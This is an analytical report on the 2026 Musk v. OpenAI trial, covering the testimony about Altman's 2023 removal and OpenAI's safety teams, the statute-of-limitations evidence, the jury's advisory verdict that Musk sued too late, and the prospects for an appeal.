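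Molo, cross-examining for Musk, suggested that OpenAI could have raised the money as a charity, as Stanford had raised $3 billion. Altman said he and Brockman had raised about $50 million from donors, and that he did not think philanthropy could put $200 billion into a nonprofit. The $200 billion is the estimated value of the nonprofit's shares, not cash it can spend. Still, $3 billion would have been far less than Microsoft's $13 billion.

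Molo also questioned Altman about deals between OpenAI and companies in which he had a financial interest. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) named the payments company Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Altman said he had disclosed his interests and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. Zilis had testified that she thought the proposed Helion deal came "super out of left field", but that Altman and Brockman had disclosed their interests and had not voted.

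Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he confirmed in court that he held an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run.

### Altman's removal in 2023

Musk's lawyers spent much of their time on November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman and reinstated him five days later. Sutskever, who had voted to remove him, testified live. The jurors watched recorded depositions of Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, on 6 May and of Tasha McCauley, a former director, on 7 May. Helen Toner, another former director, probably also appeared by deposition, because the judge's March ruling dealt with excerpts from her transcript.

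Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" in a report for other directors. He said he had been considering his concerns for about a year. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported that Toner described a pattern of behaviour rather than one decisive act, and said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. According to AI Law Wiki, Murati said Altman had set senior executives against one another and not always told her the truth, but she had still wanted him to remain chief executive.

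Sutskever said he reversed his vote because he feared the crisis would destroy OpenAI. Hundreds of employees had said they would leave for Microsoft. Altman attributed his removal to miscommunication and a breakdown of trust, and refused to agree that the board had dismissed him for lying. One of his conditions for returning was a new board that "would work with me". Molo asked whether Altman, as head of both the nonprofit and the company, could fire himself. Altman replied, "I have no present intent of doing so", Piedmont Exedra reported.

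OpenAI could not fully answer this evidence. The law firm WilmerHale had investigated the removal, but the trial court had ruled in March that OpenAI's witnesses could say only that the company had consulted lawyers. The judge did not want a second trial about the investigation.

The four former colleagues agreed closely, and Sutskever's stake of about $7 billion gave him a reason to protect the company. Their evidence that Altman was not candid with his board is therefore fairly strong. It is relevant to whether the nonprofit really controlled the business, because directors who depend on the chief executive for information cannot supervise him well if he withholds it. It does not show what Altman promised Musk in 2017.

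### How AI safety entered the trial

Musk told jurors that he founded OpenAI because AI might cure all diseases but "could also kill everyone", as quoted in NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. He also predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the following year.

On 30 April, before the jurors came in, the lawyers argued over a slide about catastrophic risk that Molo had prepared for Stuart Russell. Molo argued that the judge's pretrial order in March had barred only numerical estimates of the chance of extinction, but it had excluded Russell's whole opinion on catastrophe. The judge replied that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe at all, because the case concerned a charitable trust, not AI safety. When Molo insisted that the risk was real, she said, "I believe that you believe that", and pointed out that Musk was building the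 same technology.

Russell testified on 4 May for a fee of $5,000 an hour. He was allowed to tell jurors about discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who became emotionally dependent and developed psychosis. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* also lists cybersecurity threats and misalignment (AI acting against its makers' intentions) among the topics. He also said the first company to reach AGI would have a large and growing advantage.

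Russell's testimony gave the jurors a reason to think that control of OpenAI mattered. It did not help Musk much, because the same reasoning supports the other founders' refusal to give him control in 2017. Russell also offered no opinion on OpenAI's safety practices.

Other witnesses did address those practices. Musk said that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that when he was asked about OpenAI's "safety card", he replied, "Why would it be a card?" The term is an informal name for the document that describes a model's limits and safety tests.

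Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified live for Musk on 7 May. She had worked on a team that studied the risks of AGI, and she said OpenAI had moved from research towards products. In 2024 it dissolved her team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very powerful AI under human control. Campbell thought the mission would be hard to achieve without that work. Schizer said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely said that it needed none. Molo had asked him to assume that Altman had done this with GPT-4 Turbo, so his answer was not evidence that it happened.

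Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, testified for the company that about 200 people worked on safety. He listed teams for testing models, building safeguards and training models to follow human values, and said other teams had taken over some of the dissolved teams' research, according to Field's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). The headcount alone is little evidence of how well they do that work, and because Kolter said "some" of the research, his testimony only partly answers Campbell's complaint.

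Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's "chief futurist", testified on 13 May that the company was deeply committed to safety. He recalled telling Musk at a staff meeting in 2018 that racing to build AGI would be unsafe, and said Musk called him a "jackass". His colleagues gave him a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". On cross-examination he admitted that his OpenAI shares had been worth more than $10 million.

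When Savitt asked Musk whether he had ever called an employee a jackass, Musk said it was possible (WRVO, 2026). Lopatto and Field (2026) thought the trophy made Musk look like a liar, because he had testified that he might have said something like "Don't be a jackass". That is a little harsh, given his answer to Savitt.

### The contest over credibility

OpenAI's lawyers presented Musk as a competitor who did not follow the principles he was suing over. Savitt got him to agree that xAI is a for-profit business and has not open-sourced its latest models. When Savitt asked why he had never started a nonprofit to build AGI, Musk answered, "I did. I created OpenAI."

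Savitt also asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning trained its own models on their outputs. Musk said AI companies generally do this to one another. Pressed on whether that meant yes, he said, "Partly." According to TechRound, he later said that using other AIs to validate your own is standard practice. The admission was embarrassing and confirmed that xAI had benefited from a rival's work, but it had no bearing on what OpenAI promised him years before xAI existed.

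His bid for OpenAI was more relevant. On 10 February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and Savitt suggested they meant to run those assets for profit. The judge paused the trial to examine how evidence about the bid had been admitted, after Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document. She later criticised one of them, Marc Toberoff, for eliciting "waste of time" testimony about the bid. The bid makes it harder to believe that Musk's main concern was keeping the technology in a charity. But the nonprofit would presumably have received the purchase price, so the offer is compatible with his complaint that insiders were paying it too little.

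The judge kept the jury from seeing text messages that were evidence about Musk's motives. Two days before the trial, Musk and Brockman texted about a settlement, and when they didn't reach one, Musk wrote that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America".

Musk's lawyers concentrated on Altman. Molo first asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. In closing arguments on 14 May, Molo told the jurors that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win", Bloomberg reported. This was an overstatement, because Musk still had to prove that the trust existed, and the defence that Musk sued too late depended on what he knew, not on Altman's honesty.

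Eddy claimed that nobody corroborated Musk and that every other important witness corroborated Altman. The second claim was plainly wrong about Altman's honesty towards his own board, since Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified against him. She had a much better case on the supposed promise to Musk, because Altman and Brockman denied making one and Zilis, who had every reason to remember one, knew of none.

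## The evidence on timing, the verdict and the appeal

The jurors could decide the case without settling whether anyone had promised Musk anything. Whatever the others had told him in 2017, he sued too late if he knew enough by the summer of 2021 to suspect that they had broken a promise.

### How the deadline worked

The three-year limits put the cut-off at 5 August 2021 for the charitable trust claim and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft.

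Accounts of the unjust enrichment deadline differ. MLex's summary of the verdict form gives August 2021 for every claim against the OpenAI defendants. Local News Matters, summarizing the judge's instructions, gives a two-year limit and a cut-off of 5 August 2022. FindLaw also gives two years. The two-year limit is better supported. The difference would have mattered only if the jurors thought Musk found out between August 2021 and August 2022.

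Counting back from Musk's first lawsuit, filed in state court on 29 February 2024, would not have helped him much. The three-year limit would have reached back only to the end of February 2021, and most of the evidence that he knew dates from 2018 to 2020.

Subburam (2026), in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*, an article for a legal-AI company, describes a two-step test. OpenAI had to prove that the alleged harm happened before the cut-off. Musk could then save his claim by showing that he had not discovered the harm, knew nothing that would make a reasonable person suspect it, and could not have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The test is demanding for a claimant because a reasonable suspicion is enough to start the limitations period.

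### What Musk knew before August 2021

Most of the evidence appears in the January 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California:

- 31 August 2018: Altman sends Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, the planned for-profit. Musk does not reply.
- 6 March 2019: Altman sends him a draft announcement that describes a "capped-profit" company. Musk does not reply.
- 11 March 2019: OpenAI announces the company. After seeing press coverage, Musk asks Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm".
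- September 2020: after reports that Microsoft has an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, Musk writes publicly that this seems "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft".

At trial he also conceded that he had known about Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, according to Subburam.

The 2020 post was the most damaging item. Musk claimed that he gave money on condition that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source, but in the post, eleven months before the cut-off, he complained that it was no longer open and that a company had taken it over. The post was especially useful to Microsoft because it named the company, and Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, returned to it "again and again", Local News Matters reported. Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives the following month record Nadella saying that they needed to think through Musk's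 view of "closed openai". The notes were awkward for Microsoft on the question of what it knew, but they helped its argument on timing because they show that Musk's complaint was clear enough for Microsoft's executives to discuss.

Musk also had people he could ask about OpenAI's plans, since the judge found that those close to him received information about them. Zilis, as a director, would have known about Microsoft's second investment in March 2021. If she kept her board work from Musk, as she testified, he did not learn from her what she knew as a director, but he could have asked her.

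Musk said in his deposition that he suspected in 2017 that he was being "swindled." This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had not yet created the for-profit and he could only have suspected a plan.

Musk's best evidence on timing was what Altman had apparently not told him. The judge found nothing to suggest that Altman had told him the details of the profit cap, which was above $250 billion, or that the nonprofit had transferred nearly all its assets. But OpenAI publicly announced in March 2019 that the first investors could earn up to a hundred times their money and that the new company now employed most of the staff. Musk wrote to Altman about the coverage that day. A reasonably diligent person who had donated $38 million would probably have read the announcement.

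Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes another of the defendants' timing arguments, that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before the limitations period began. If so, any misuse of the cash itself also predated that period. Musk could still complain about the technology his money had helped to build, but OpenAI had moved most of its existing technology to the for-profit in 2019.

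### Why Musk dated the breach to 2023

Musk testified that Microsoft's $10 billion investment changed his mind. He heard about it in late 2022, before the companies signed in January 2023, and reasoned that nobody would invest that much without expecting a large return. If the jurors had accepted late 2022 as the date, all three claims would have been in time, though the unjust enrichment claim only by a few months.

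Musk had explanations for the earlier events too. When OpenAI's lawyer confronted him with the term sheet, he answered that a capped profit "hasn't violated the nonprofit's goal". He said that after his 2020 post, Altman texted him that OpenAI was staying on its mission as a nonprofit. He had also been assured in the draft announcement that investors "should never expect a profit". Subburam treats these reassurances as the core of Musk's argument for his delay. They help him, since a person who asks about a problem and gets a false answer has a decent excuse for not suing. But Altman's text did not change the fact that Microsoft had an exclusive licence, which Musk could see for himself.

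In his closing argument, Molo called the 2023 deal a "horse of a different color". Musk's side said that it removed the profit caps, according to the Daily Journal. The terms in the January order show that it raised Microsoft's cap and let it grow, but did not remove it:

| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Most Microsoft could receive | Multiple of the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
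| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 percent a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

For each dollar invested, the 2023 deal began on the same terms as the 2021 deal and was much less generous than the one in 2019. Its size was new, as was the annual increase that would double the ceiling in about four years. Microsoft also received wider rights to OpenAI's technology. These are real differences, but only of degree, and Musk had said the first two deals did not trouble him.

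Which event counted as the breach therefore decided the case. Musk sued more than five years after OpenAI created the for-profit and transferred staff and technology to it, but about nineteen months after the 2023 deal.

This was a problem for Musk, because much of his best evidence of a breach came from 2019: the asset transfer, the $250 billion cap and the first exclusive licence. The more his lawyers emphasized those facts, the more they suggested that he should have sued by 2022. He could have said that the 2019 transfer was a breach that OpenAI hid from him. Instead he testified that the early arrangement was acceptable, which helped his argument on timing but conceded part of his case on the merits. The defendants had a milder version of the same problem, since they argued that Musk should have noticed a wrong they said had never happened.

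### The verdict

Judge Gonzalez Rogers had refused to decide whether Musk sued before the deadline, both when the defendants moved to dismiss the suit and when they asked for judgment without a trial. She thought the answer depended on disputed facts, so she left it to the jury, the Daily Journal reported.

The jurors, six women and three men, began deliberating on the morning of Monday 18 May. While they deliberated, the judge heard evidence on remedies. Musk's damages expert, Wazzan, had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to say there was a verdict. The jurors had reached it unanimously in less than two hours.

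According to Chakraborty's account of the completed form, the jurors answered yes to Questions 1 and 3, finding that the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims were both brought too late. Those answers ended their work, so they left blank the questions on whether Musk had proved his claims, on Microsoft, and on the defences of laches and unclean hands. OpenAI had based the unclean hands defence on Musk's attempts to hire away its employees for a rival AI business.

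Some coverage described these answers imprecisely. SFist (2026) reported that the jury had also found the claim against Microsoft too late, but the jurors never answered that question. The judge dismissed that claim because it could not succeed without the main one. Law360 first reported that the jury had "cleared" OpenAI of breaching the trust, then explained in the same article that the verdict concerned only the deadline.

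The jurors also did not necessarily think Musk was lying. Swift and Miller (2026) wrote in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* that the jury found he knew about OpenAI's conduct before August 2021, but the instructions also allowed a yes if he should have known. Jurors who believed he first felt cheated in late 2022 could still have answered yes if they thought a reasonable person would have been suspicious by 2020.

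The judge accepted the verdict at once. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Michigan Public. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, so she was ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". She told the parties a brief written ruling would follow.

Musk replied on X that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits, "just on a calendar technicality". He wrote that Altman and Brockman had beyond question enriched themselves by stealing a charity: "The only question is WHEN they did it!" He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits. But his second remark somewhat undermines his dismissal of the timing as a technicality, because he had just lost on the question of when they did it and when he should have noticed.

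### What an appeal would have to overcome

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. That overstates the ruling's reach, because a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and the court did not approve of anything the defendants had done.

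The appeal is slightly unusual because the jury was advisory. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, explained in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that the verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to find the facts herself and state her legal conclusions separately. The Ninth Circuit would review her findings rather than the jury's answers. Her findings can be short, but they must make clear which event started the limitations period and why. Otherwise, the appeals court could send the case back for a fuller explanation.

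An appeals court overturns a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, which means it must be firmly convinced that she made a mistake. If the evidence supports two reasonable views, her choice between them stands. The appeals court decides questions of law without deferring to her. After the verdict, the judge suggested that Musk would have a difficult appeal because, as Fortune (2026) reported, she regarded the timing of his suit as a factual issue.

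The judge's earlier rulings make a factual appeal even harder. Musk's side can point out that she twice found the timing evidence open to dispute, but an appeals court defers when the evidence could reasonably support either side.

Musk would do better to look for a legal error. He could argue that the 2023 deal was a separate breach with its own three-year clock, so his knowledge of the 2019 company did not matter. California courts sometimes treat a series of wrongs this way. He could also argue that the judge gave too little legal weight to Altman's reassurances, or that she should not have dismissed the Microsoft claim when the jury had made no finding under that claim's later cut-off date. The separate-breach argument looks the most promising because it fits his testimony that he had no objection to the first two deals, but it would still have to overcome the similarity of the deals'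 terms. He has little room to challenge the use of an advisory jury, since he agreed to it in April.

A successful appeal would probably return the case to Oakland, where Musk would still have to prove that his gifts created a trust.

Parties can normally appeal only after a final judgment on every claim, and this trial covered three claims out of dozens. A judge can enter final judgment on part of a case if there is no good reason to wait. Molo said he expected to ask for permission to appeal early, Local News Matters reported. Musk would have thirty days from the entry of such a judgment to file a notice of appeal.

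### The antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims

The verdict did not decide the antitrust claims that the judge had set aside in April 2025, but the trial did not help Musk with them. Witnesses spent three weeks describing how fiercely AI companies compete, and the judge remarked afterwards that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*). Antitrust plaintiffs usually have to show harm to competition as a whole, so the remark was a bad sign for Musk.

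OpenAI's 2025 counterclaims were also unresolved. They accuse Musk of a campaign to damage the company, including a sham $97.4 billion bid for its assets.

By 1 July 2026 the judge had appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate. The talks covered the antitrust claims, any counterclaims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment", as quoted in MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). The last category would include the claims Musk lost at trial if the judge had not yet entered final judgment on them.

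On 10 July, in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims. They doubted that the claims would get far, given the judge's scepticism and Microsoft's defence at trial.

That order is the last confirmed step in the case. As of early December 2026, no written findings from the judge, final judgment, motion for a new trial, notice of appeal or appeal briefs have been confirmed, though they may exist. No settlement or ruling on the counterclaims has been confirmed either.

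### Was it a fair way to end the case?

Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told reporters that the decision was "a substantive one", not a technicality, and that Musk had been sitting on his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. The jury made no finding about Musk's motives, and the same deadline would have barred the claims of a donor with no rival company. But Savitt had a point about delay. Musk did not sue in 2019 or 2020, when a court could have reversed the changes with much less disruption. By the time he sued, Microsoft had committed another $12 billion, thousands of people had taken jobs at OpenAI, and he had a competing business. Deadlines exist partly to protect people who build on an arrangement that nobody has challenged. They also reduce the need for courts to rely on old memories, as this court had to throughout the trial.

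Molo stressed that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust", a claim for which he thought the evidence was strong. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an article from the University of Western Australia, similarly argues that a verdict on a deadline concerns timing, not purpose. It describes OpenAI as, in practice, a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. James Rubinowitz, who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that "the whole thing ended on a calendar", but added that the trial had put the worst documents about OpenAI's governance permanently on the public record.

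The objection is strongest because a charity's assets are meant to benefit the public, and the public did not wait too long to sue. But California's attorney general also represents the public and has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so the state still had time to act on the 2019 transfer when Musk lost. The attorney general had already looked into the restructuring, though, and had not objected.

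Judge Gonzalez Rogers had let Musk sue partly because officials cannot police every charity alone. A three-year limit on suing makes donors less able to help when a charity changes gradually. Musk tolerated the term sheet, the capped company and two Microsoft investments before he sued over the third. To avoid his mistake, a donor would have to sue at the first worrying step, when the charity can still plausibly say that nothing important has changed.
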